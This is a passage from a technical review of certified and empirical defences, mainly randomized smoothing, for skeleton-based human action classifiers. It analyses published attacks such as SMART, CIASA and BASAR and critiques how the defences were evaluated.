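For certification, Zheng and colleagues classify 1,000 noisy copies and count votes instead of averaging scores. They compute a lower bound on the leading class's share of the votes and an upper bound on the runner-up's, with 95% confidence, and put both into the full radius formula. Because this takes a lot of computing time, they mainly evaluated HCN. Their written algorithm specifies a normally trained network, but for the reported results they trained HCN with the same noise they used for certification.

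HCN reached a certified accuracy of about 50% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, but lost 10 to 20 percentage points of clean accuracy. Even 1,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 2.75σ at this confidence level, so σ must have been at least 0.18. If the coordinates are in metres, the network had to recognise actions with each joint typically displaced by more than 30 cm in every frame.

The certified distance exceeds the average length of the untargeted attacks on undefended HCN, which was 0.29 to 0.33. For about half of the test clips, therefore, no attack of that size can change the answer. The targeted attacks averaged 0.63 to 0.67, so most of them probably exceed the certified distance.

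The confidence level is lower than usual, with an error probability of 5% per clip instead of the customary 0.1%, so some of the certificates may be false. If every clip that should not be certified had a 5% chance of being certified anyway, a measured certified accuracy of 50% would correspond to a true value of about 47%, which does not change the overall conclusion.

The procedure chooses the two leading classes from the same votes it uses for the bounds, which would normally bias the result. Zheng and colleagues use Leo Goodman's method, which bounds the shares of all classes simultaneously, so choosing two of them afterwards doesn't introduce bias. However, Goodman's bounds are approximate, unlike the exact Clopper–Pearson bound.

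The procedure also compares the radius with the distance between the original and attacked recordings. A live monitoring system receives only one of the two, so it could not use this procedure.

### Accuracy under attack without noise training

The second experiment used normally trained networks, weak noise and the four-step procedure with 50 copies. Zheng and colleagues generated the attacks with β = 1 and measured these accuracies:

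| Network and test | Published clean accuracy, undefended | Untargeted, σ = 0.01 | Untargeted, σ = 0.02 | Targeted, σ = 0.01 | Targeted, σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCN, cross-view | 91.1% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| HCN, cross-subject | 86.5% | 50.6% | 51.4% | 67.1% | 58.3% |
| 2s-AGCN, cross-view | 95.1% | 51.0% | 42.2% | 60.8% | 50.5% |
| 2s-AGCN, cross-subject | 88.5% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 42.2% | 44.1% |

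The same attacks succeeded almost every time without the defence, so the improvement is large. Only 6 of the 16 results exceed 60% accuracy, and five of those are for HCN, although the paper's introduction reports accuracy of over 60% "under different settings".

The clean accuracies come from the papers that introduced the two networks and were measured without noise or a filter, so some of the drop from 91.1% to 62.0% may be due to the defence itself. Doubling the noise lowered accuracy in five of the eight comparisons, by up to 10.3 percentage points, and raised it by at most 1.9 points in the other three. This suggests that even σ = 0.02 is more noise than a normally trained network tolerates well.

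How far an attack moved a skeleton sequence does not explain whether the defence stopped it. Targeted attacks on HCN moved the sequences about twice as far as untargeted ones, yet the defended network classified more of the targeted examples correctly. A targeted attack has to reach one particular class, so it may end in a small region of that class, and a little noise may be enough to move the sequence out again. If so, the measured protection depends on how precisely the attack was fitted to the undefended network.

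Zheng and colleagues do not describe an attack that computes gradients through the noise and the filter. Such an attack would be straightforward because the filter is a fixed weighted average with a simple gradient, and the attacker can average over the noise as described earlier. With 200 steps and 50 noise draws per step, the attack would take 10,000 gradient computations per clip. An adaptive attack like this could considerably lower the accuracies in the table.

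### Why the certificate does not cover the defended networks

Zheng and colleagues present one defence with an inference procedure and a certification procedure, so a reader could easily take the certificate as an explanation for the accuracy under attack. But the two results belong to different classifiers:

| | Certified result | Empirical result |
|---|---|---|
| Network | HCN | HCN and 2s-AGCN |
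| Training | With noise | Normal |
| Noise level | At least 0.18 | 0.01 or 0.02 |
| Noisy copies | 1,000 | 50 |
| Decision | Most votes | Highest average score |

Voting and averaging can pick different classes even from the same copies. Suppose there are two classes, and class A leads by 1 point in 40 of the 50 copies while class B leads by 5 points in the other ten. A gets 80% of the votes, but B has the higher average because its leads add up to 50 points and A's add up to 40. If the vote shares were exact, the theorem would certify A with a radius of 0.84σ, but the procedure in use would return B.

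Raw scores have no upper or lower limit, so an attack that affects very few copies could in principle shift the average by any amount. A defender must therefore limit the scores before certifying an average, as Bahari and colleagues did when they clamped their forecasters' outputs. Converting each copy's scores to probabilities between 0 and 1 would also work. The average probability of each class would then replace its vote share in the radius formula.

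Changing the decision rule would not be enough, because the noise is too weak. With σ = 0.02, 1,000 unanimous votes and 95% confidence, the largest certifiable radius is about 0.055, and Goodman's bounds give a slightly smaller one. With the 50 copies used in the actual procedure, the radius would be at most 0.031. The untargeted attacks' perturbations averaged 0.29 to 0.53, roughly five to ten times the larger radius.

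More votes could not close this gap, because certifying a distance of 0.29, or 14.5σ, would require the network to misclassify fewer than one noisy copy in 10⁴⁷. The defender would need more noise and a network trained to handle it, as in the certified experiment. The 40% to 79% accuracies are empirical, not certified.

### Later certificates for skeletons and poses

Wang, Diao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers*, wrote that nobody had studied smoothing for these classifiers except in "a simple and direct application" in a technical report, probably that of Zheng and colleagues. As of December 2026, the HCN result still appears to be the only published certified accuracy for a skeleton action classifier. There appears to be none for gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk.

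Wang and colleagues object that Gaussian noise is equally strong in all directions, while adversarial motions tend to lie close to natural ones. Their defence, BEAT, is a form of adversarial training and provides no certificate. It favours altered motions whose bone lengths, positions, velocities and accelerations resemble those of the original.

The objection does not rule out smoothing, because the noise need not be equally strong everywhere. A defender could use noise of strength σ₁ for slow changes and a smaller σ₂ for the rest. Rescaling the coordinates then turns the usual theorem into the condition

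√( ‖δ_slow‖²/σ₁² + ‖δ_rest‖²/σ₂² ) < Φ⁻¹(pA)

where δ_slow and δ_rest are the slow and remaining parts of the perturbation, at right angles to each other. With σ₁ = 0.2, σ₂ = 0.05 and pA = 0.95, the certificate covers slow changes up to 0.33 and trembling up to 0.08. The disadvantage is that a network cannot average out slow noise over neighbouring frames, so accuracy might fall sharply. Nobody appears to have tested this on skeletons.

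The newest skeleton defence, *QCLR*, published in October 2026, has no certificate either. It rounds each coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.1, which absorbs many small changes, but moving a coordinate from 0.0499 to 0.0501 still changes its rounded value from 0 to 0.1. The experiments compare QCLR with BEAT and a general form of adversarial training, but not with smoothing. Because the rounding is a fixed operation, a defender could add noise before it and certify the combination, as with the filter.

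The pedestrian certificates of Bahari and colleagues and *TrajRS* cover only a single moving point per person.

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, come closer to action recognition. They certify classifiers that process a continuous stream, and test them on speech and on human activities recorded by sensors. The classifier sees only the latest w items and uses a single noisy copy of each. If the attacker changes the items by an average ℓ2 distance of ε, average accuracy over the whole stream falls by at most

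w · ( 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1 )

This limit does not grow with the length of the recording, so it avoids the problem of the hour-long attack discussed earlier, but it does grow with the length of the window. For a skeleton classifier with a 60-frame window, an average change of 1% of σ per frame could lower accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. The guarantee also covers only the average over the stream, so an attacker could leave most of the stream alone and use the whole budget to hide one fall.

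Other researchers have certified the step before classification, in which a network locates keypoints in an image, such as joints or the corners of an object. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) uses neural network verification instead of smoothing. It represents possible image changes as all mixtures of a set of altered images, and checks that the keypoints stay accurate enough for pose estimation. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies all keypoints jointly, and calls research on verifying keypoint detectors "relatively limited".

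The two kinds of guarantee could complement each other. If a verified detector kept every joint within 5 mm of its correct position, the total error over 25 joints and 60 frames would be at most 0.005 × √1,500 = 0.19 m. A skeleton classifier with a certified radius of 0.5 m would therefore give the same answer under any change to the video covered by the detector's guarantee. This would require extending existing keypoint verification, which starts from single images, to three-dimensional joint positions over a whole clip.

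## What attacks do to smoothed skeleton classifiers

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues found that smoothing with weak noise kept accuracy between 40% and 62% under untargeted attack, but they describe no attack designed to account for the noise. In later tests, an attack with 1,000 steps reduced the accuracy of four smoothed networks on NTU60 to zero.

### Attacks that keep a motion believable

SMART, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, starts from the original motion and alters it to minimise a weighted sum:

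L = 0.4 · L_class + 0.6 · L_motion

L_class falls as the classifier's answer moves away from the original class. L_motion measures how visible the change is:

L_motion = 0.7 · (change in bone lengths)² + 0.3 · [ 0.6 · (change in positions)² + 0.4 · (change in accelerations)² ]

The formula leaves out velocity because matching positions, velocities and accelerations together constrained the search too much. The attack follows the gradient of L with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step for each coordinate. In the original tests, the attack took at most 300 steps and made five undefended networks misclassify 92.5% to 100% of the clips they had classified correctly. People who compared the original and altered motions side by side missed the change about 82% of the time.

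The acceleration term penalises slow changes less than fast ones. If acceleration is measured from frame to frame, a tremble that alternates every frame adds about 12 times as much to the bracket as an equally large sway that repeats every 30 frames. The five-frame filter in Zheng and colleagues' defence removes the tremble but lets through 98% of the sway. The filter therefore hardly affects the changes that SMART penalises least.

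CIASA, by Jian Liu, Naveed Akhtar and Ajmal Mian, works more like PGD. After each step it clips every joint's movement to a fixed limit and realigns the skeleton to restore the bones. It also uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to distinguish real motions from altered ones, to push the attack towards plausible movement. Zheng and colleagues object that the realignment may undo part of the step's effect. In a comparison on HDM05 using the 2s-AGCN network, people missed 81% of SMART's changes and 49% of CIASA's, although both attacks fooled the network about 99% of the time. With the ST-GCN network, people missed 90% of the changes from both attacks.

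*BASAR* (Diao, Shao and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack that needs only the predicted class. It searches along the boundary between two classes and repeatedly moves the altered motion back towards natural movement. It uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by making gradients misleading. The attack by Chang and colleagues (2026) also aims for natural motion but does not require the result to stay close to the original, so it can more easily end up outside an ℓ2 radius.

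*Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition* (Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto, 2021) changes only the lengths of the bones, so the attacker has about 30 numbers to adjust. Tanaka and colleagues tried adversarial training as a defence, but not smoothing. Their attack suits the bone-length certificate calculated earlier.

### Accuracy after 1,000 steps

Wang and Diao (2023), in *Post-train Black-box Defense via Bayesian Boundary Correction*, used smoothing as a baseline for their own defence. They tested four networks on three datasets, with 60 frames per clip. SMART ran for 1,000 steps. CIASA ran for 1,000 steps on HDM05 but only 100 on the two NTU datasets, where 1,000 would have taken about a month on one graphics card. Their 2024 revision gives these accuracies:

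| Dataset and network | Clean, undefended | Clean, smoothed | SMART, undefended | SMART, smoothed | CIASA, undefended | CIASA, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU60, ST-GCN | 76.8% | 75.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| NTU60, CTR-GCN | 82.9% | 82.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| NTU60, SGN | 86.2% | 83.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| NTU60, MS-G3D | 89.4% | 88.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| HDM05, ST-GCN | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0% | 3.6% | 0% | 2.9% |
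| HDM05, CTR-GCN | 94.2% | 92.1% | 9.9% | 17.1% | 8.8% | 18.3% |
| HDM05, SGN | 94.2% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| HDM05, MS-G3D | 93.8% | 93.0% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

Smoothing lowered clean accuracy on NTU60 by at most 3.2 percentage points, but it gave little protection from SMART. The highest accuracy of a smoothed network under that attack was 17.1%, for CTR-GCN on HDM05, only 7.2 points above the undefended network. On NTU120, the smoothed networks kept at most 0.1% accuracy against SMART and 3.6% against CIASA.

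The other baselines did little better against SMART on NTU60. Networks trained with any of three forms of adversarial training all had 0% accuracy under attack, and those trained with random noise on their weights had at most 5.6%. Smoothing was the fastest to train, taking 24 hours for MS-G3D on NTU60 compared with 103 for ordinary adversarial training.

The smoothing settings are in the appendix to the earlier paper on BEAT, in which Wang and colleagues first reported these attacks. They used the five-frame filter, with σ = 0.5 on HDM05 and σ = 0.1 on both NTU datasets, where σ = 0.5 severely reduced accuracy. They don't state how many noisy copies each prediction used, or whether the attack averaged its gradients over the noise. They describe such averaging only for attacks on their own defence.

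SMART reduced accuracy on NTU60 to 0% without averaging over the noise, so averaging could not have lowered it further. But averaging might well have reduced the 17.1% accuracy on HDM05 or the 10.0% against CIASA, so these figures are upper bounds on the robust accuracy.

### Steps and distance

Wang and colleagues also plot SMART's success rate against the number of steps, from 20 to 1,000. Most of the baseline defences partly resist the shortest attacks, but their robustness falls rapidly as the number of steps grows, until they fail completely. The researchers say this happens because the baselines depend too much on the strength of the attacks used in training. That may explain why adversarial training fails, since it used attacks of only 20 steps, but smoothing trains on random noise instead of attacks.

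For smoothing, the size of the change is a likelier explanation. SMART has no ℓ2 limit, although both papers call it an ℓ2 attack. L_motion penalizes larger changes but doesn't cap them, so the attack may still make them if they fool the classifier. Extra steps in PGD with a fixed limit improve the search within the same region, but in SMART they also let the motion move further from the original, so the curves combine the effects of a better search and a larger change.

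The two papers give different learning rates for SMART, 0.005 in the earlier one and 0.01 in the later one. Adam moves a coordinate by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so 1,000 steps could in principle move it by 5 units at the lower rate or 10 at the higher. But the smoothing results in both papers come from the same attacks. The earlier paper reports a success rate of 81.5% on the HDM05 clips that the smoothed CTR-GCN had classified correctly, which were 92.1% of the total. The remaining 18.5% of those clips are about 17% of the total, which matches the 17.1% in the later paper. One of the two learning rates is therefore probably a mistake.

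Neither paper gives the length of the changes that fooled the smoothed networks. The researchers also did not repeat the 2021 user study on these changes, so it is unclear how many of the 1,000-step attacks a person would notice.

### Why the 2020 results were so much better

The results from 2020 and from Wang and Diao can both be right, because the attacks and defences differed in several ways.

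The most important difference is probably which network each attack targeted. Zheng and colleagues computed their attacks against normally trained networks and appear to have added the defence afterwards. Wang and colleagues trained each defended network first, then attacked it on the test clips it classified correctly. Their attack could therefore use the gradients of a network that had already adapted to noise, even if it did not average over the noise in the vote.

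The attacks also had different stopping points. Zheng and colleagues minimise

max( score of the right class − highest other score + m, 0 )

where m is the lead they want the wrong class to have. Once the wrong class leads by m, this quantity is zero and gives the attack no reason to go further. An altered motion can therefore end just inside the wrong class, where noise and filtering may carry it back. SMART instead maximises the cross-entropy loss, which keeps growing as the classifier becomes surer of a wrong answer. It also ran for 1,000 steps, while the 2020 attack settled after about 200.

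Noise strength cannot explain the gap. Wang and colleagues used σ = 0.1 on NTU60, five to ten times the level used in 2020, and trained the networks to handle the noise. Both changes should have helped the defence, and the filter was almost the same as in 2020.

Some of the gap comes from the choice of test. The highest 2020 figures are for the cross-view test, but Wang and colleagues used only the cross-subject test, where the 2020 accuracies under untargeted attacks ranged from 40.2% to 51.4%. The networks also differed, so comparing any two figures doesn't isolate the effect of a single change. Still, a drop from at least 40% to 0% on every network is too large to attribute to the choice of networks alone, and the 2020 accuracies are poor evidence of how well the defence would work against an attack aimed at it.

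### Attacks outside the certified radius

None of these attacks contradicts a certificate. With σ = 0.1, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 0.381, and 1,000 votes certify at most 0.246. If SMART's first step moves each of a clip's 4,500 coordinates by 0.005, the clip moves an ℓ2 distance of 0.335. The term that penalizes visible changes may later pull some coordinates back, but SMART does not require the final motion to stay within the certified radius.

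CIASA's limits are even wider. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of 0.01 at the hips, 0.05 at the knees, 0.15 at the ankles and 0.25 at the feet. The two feet have 360 coordinates over 60 frames, so changes to the feet alone may reach a length of 0.25 × √360 = 4.7, twelve times the largest radius that 100,000 votes could certify.

The same reasoning applies to HCN, which has a certified accuracy of about 50% at distance 0.5. If SMART were limited to that distance, it could fool the smoothed network on at most about half of the clips, apart from errors in the votes. Wang and Diao did not test that network or limit SMART to that distance.

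The 0% shows how narrow the guarantee is. On NTU60, an attack that penalises visible changes made every smoothed network misclassify every clip, using changes larger than the certified radius. A defender who relies on the certificate needs another way to rule out such changes.

### Does equal noise in all directions explain the failure?

Wang and Diao repeat the BEAT paper's objection to smoothing, that equal noise does not account for how close adversarial motions lie to natural ones. The 2021 SMART paper supports part of this view. SMART moved fast and accelerating joints the most, and it often changed joints in the same limb together. Wang and colleagues therefore suggested training with noise concentrated around the direction of attack instead of purely random noise.

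Equal noise in every direction still covers the natural ones. Suppose the natural changes to a clip lie in 100 of its 4,500 directions. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 1.0 within those 100 directions, the same as if the defender had added noise only there. The noise in the other 4,400 directions has a typical length of 6.6 and makes the action harder to recognise. Ignoring the structure of motion therefore reduces accuracy, which matters only if avoiding that loss would let the defender use a larger σ. The loss was small at σ = 0.1 but severe at 0.5, so noise shaped like motion might help at the higher level, though Wang and Diao did not test this.

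Their comparison with other defences doesn't isolate the direction of the noise either. Adversarial training uses the most harmful changes it can find, not noise spread equally in all directions, and it also left 0% accuracy against SMART on NTU60. The researchers limited the changes to 0.005 per coordinate when training these baselines. When they raised the limit to 0.05 for one method, TRADES, it resisted SMART better but lost clean accuracy, so the size of the changes in training clearly matters, whatever their direction.

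A more direct test comes from the earlier paper. BEAT leaves the original network alone, adds several small networks behind it, trains them on near-natural motions and averages their outputs. Wang and colleagues compared it with a version that trains the small networks on ordinary TRADES examples. These are SMART's success rates after 1,000 steps against SGN on NTU60:

| Small networks added | BEAT, trained on near-natural motions | Trained on TRADES examples |
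|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 57.1% | 80.4% |
| 5 | 40.1% | 59.0% |
| 7 | 27.4% | 49.0% |

Using the structure of motion to shape the training examples lowers the attack success rate by nearly 22 percentage points with seven small networks, but makes almost no difference with one. Going from one network to seven without using that structure lowers the success rate by 48 points, so the number of networks accounts for more of the measured protection than the shape of the training examples.

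Whether adversarial motions lie close to natural ones also depends on the classifier. The BASAR attack is designed to keep motions natural, and Wang and colleagues measured how often it did so against undefended networks. On HDM05, 91% of its results were natural for ST-GCN, 89% for SGN, 45% for CTR-GCN and 5% for MS-G3D. On NTU60, the share was 83% for SGN but at most 2.2% for the other three. NTU60's noisy recordings may make natural motion harder to define, but the results still differ between networks on the same data.

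*Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022), which extends the BASAR study, argues that a person could in theory perform BASAR's motions in front of a real camera because they are natural. Given the shares above, the argument would apply on NTU60 to most of the motions that fool SGN but to hardly any that fool the other networks.

### The rival defence and its gradients

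Wang and Diao's defence, Bayesian Boundary Correction (BBC), extends BEAT to images and other data. Its skeleton results are BEAT's, converted from attack success rates to accuracies. With five small networks, it kept 22% to 60% accuracy against SMART on NTU60, where smoothing kept none, and 33% to 75% on HDM05. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points. BBC provides no certificate, so a stronger attack could lower the accuracies measured against SMART.

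Wang and Diao ran several checks for gradients that mislead the attacker. On CIFAR-10, a one-step attack did less damage than an iterative one, and larger changes did more damage than smaller ones, as expected with reliable gradients. For skeletons, they built EoT-SMART, an attack that averages the gradient over several randomly interpolated motions at each step. Accuracy under EoT-SMART was at most 3.2 percentage points lower than under SMART.

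EoT-SMART is designed for defences whose outputs vary at random. Once trained, BBC uses the same five small networks for every input, so there is little randomness to average out. Vanishing gradients are more likely to obstruct the attack. Wang and Diao report that the components of the average gradient shrink towards zero as they add networks, and they attribute BBC's robustness to this. Athalye and colleagues list vanishing gradients among the ways a defence can look stronger than it is.

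A gradient can be close to zero even when a small change to the input would cause a misclassification. If the right class leads by 30 in raw score, the cross-entropy gradient contains a factor of about e⁻³⁰, or 10⁻¹³. Adam usually enlarges small gradients by dividing them by their recent size, but it adds a constant to the divisor, by default 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ moves a coordinate by only about 1% of the learning rate. SMART uses both cross-entropy loss and Adam, so a very confident network could slow the attack without being robust.

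The CIFAR-10 experiments point in this direction. Wang and Diao found it difficult for BBC to withstand AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and tried adding BBC to a network that had also learned to model the images themselves. The accuracies were:

| Attack | Network alone | With BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss | 6.6% | 85.4% |
| Gradient attack on differences between scores | 12.5% | 22.7% |
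| Search for the nearest class boundary | 10.9% | 74.4% |
| Random search without gradients | 18.7% | 44.8% |
| All four together | 5.5% | 15.5% |

The first two attacks differ mainly in the loss they use, yet accuracy is 85.4% under the first and 22.7% under the second. Random search, which doesn't use the network's parameters, also does far more damage than the gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss. Both results are typical signs of misleading gradients. BBC still raises accuracy under all four attacks by ten points, so some of its protection is real. For skeletons, an attacker could replace the cross-entropy loss in SMART with differences between raw scores, like those Zheng and colleagues used in 2020. The published gradient test keeps SMART's loss and changes only the averaging.

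BASAR provides another check on BBC because it needs no gradients. The attack always succeeded, so Wang and Diao measured how far it had to move the joints. On NTU60, BBC increased the average deviation from 0.03 to 0.05 for ST-GCN and from 0.06 to 0.08 for SGN, but left it at 0.09 for MS-G3D, the network on which BBC looked strongest against SMART. The test also favours the defence, because Wang and colleagues trained BBC's predecessor with different settings for BASAR than for the other attacks, and a real defender would not know in advance which attack to expect.

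Wang and Diao also tried to improve the results against AutoAttack by adding Gaussian noise, the main ingredient of smoothing, to the attacked images. With σ = 0.03, clean accuracy was 85.2%. Accuracy under attack was 39.8% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and 13.3% when it could change them by up to 8/255. They added the noise to finished adversarial examples, so an attack that averaged over the noise would probably lower accuracy further.

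### Attackers who know less

Tests with weaker attackers tend to make any skeleton defence look good. Wang and colleagues computed SMART attacks on a surrogate, 2s-AGCN, and tried them on four undefended networks trained on NTU60. The attacks fooled SGN 74% of the time, but ST-GCN, CTR-GCN and MS-G3D less than 2% of the time. The researchers left transfer attacks out of their main comparison because the outcome depends so much on the surrogate.

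*Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition with Skeleton-Motion-Informed Gradient* (Lu et al., 2023) tests smoothing against a weak attacker, who cannot see or query the target model and has neither its training data nor the labels. The attack learns what natural motion looks like and uses that to choose a direction of change. The fooling rate fell as σ rose. This fits the idea that noise hides small changes, but such an attacker cannot adapt to the noise or check whether an attempt has worked, so the result does not carry over to an attacker who has the model's parameters.

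If an attack succeeds without being adapted to the defence, that is good evidence that the defence fails at the distances the attack used, but a failed attack of this kind proves little. The table rates the tests of smoothing and of BBC on that basis.

| Test | Attacker's knowledge | Adaptation to the defence | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, smoothing, NTU60 | Parameters | None described for noise or filter | 40% to 79% accuracy | Weak evidence of protection |
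| Wang and Diao, SMART on smoothing, NTU60 and NTU120 | Parameters | No averaging over noise reported | 0% to 0.1% accuracy | Strong evidence of failure, at unknown distances |
| Wang and Diao, SMART on smoothing, HDM05 | Parameters | No averaging over noise reported | 3.6% to 17.1% accuracy | Strong evidence of little protection |
| Wang and Diao, CIASA on smoothing, all datasets | Parameters | No averaging over noise reported | 1.0% to 18.3% accuracy | Strong evidence of little protection, within wide limits |
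| Lu and colleagues, smoothing | No model, queries, training data or labels | None | Fooling rate falls as σ rises | Very weak evidence of protection |
| Wang and Diao, EoT-SMART on BBC, HDM05 and NTU60 | Parameters | Averaged gradients, same loss | 22% to 72% accuracy | Weak to moderate evidence of protection |
| Wang and Diao, BASAR on BBC, all datasets | Predicted class | Queries the defended model directly | Always succeeds, often with larger changes | Good evidence that any gain is modest |
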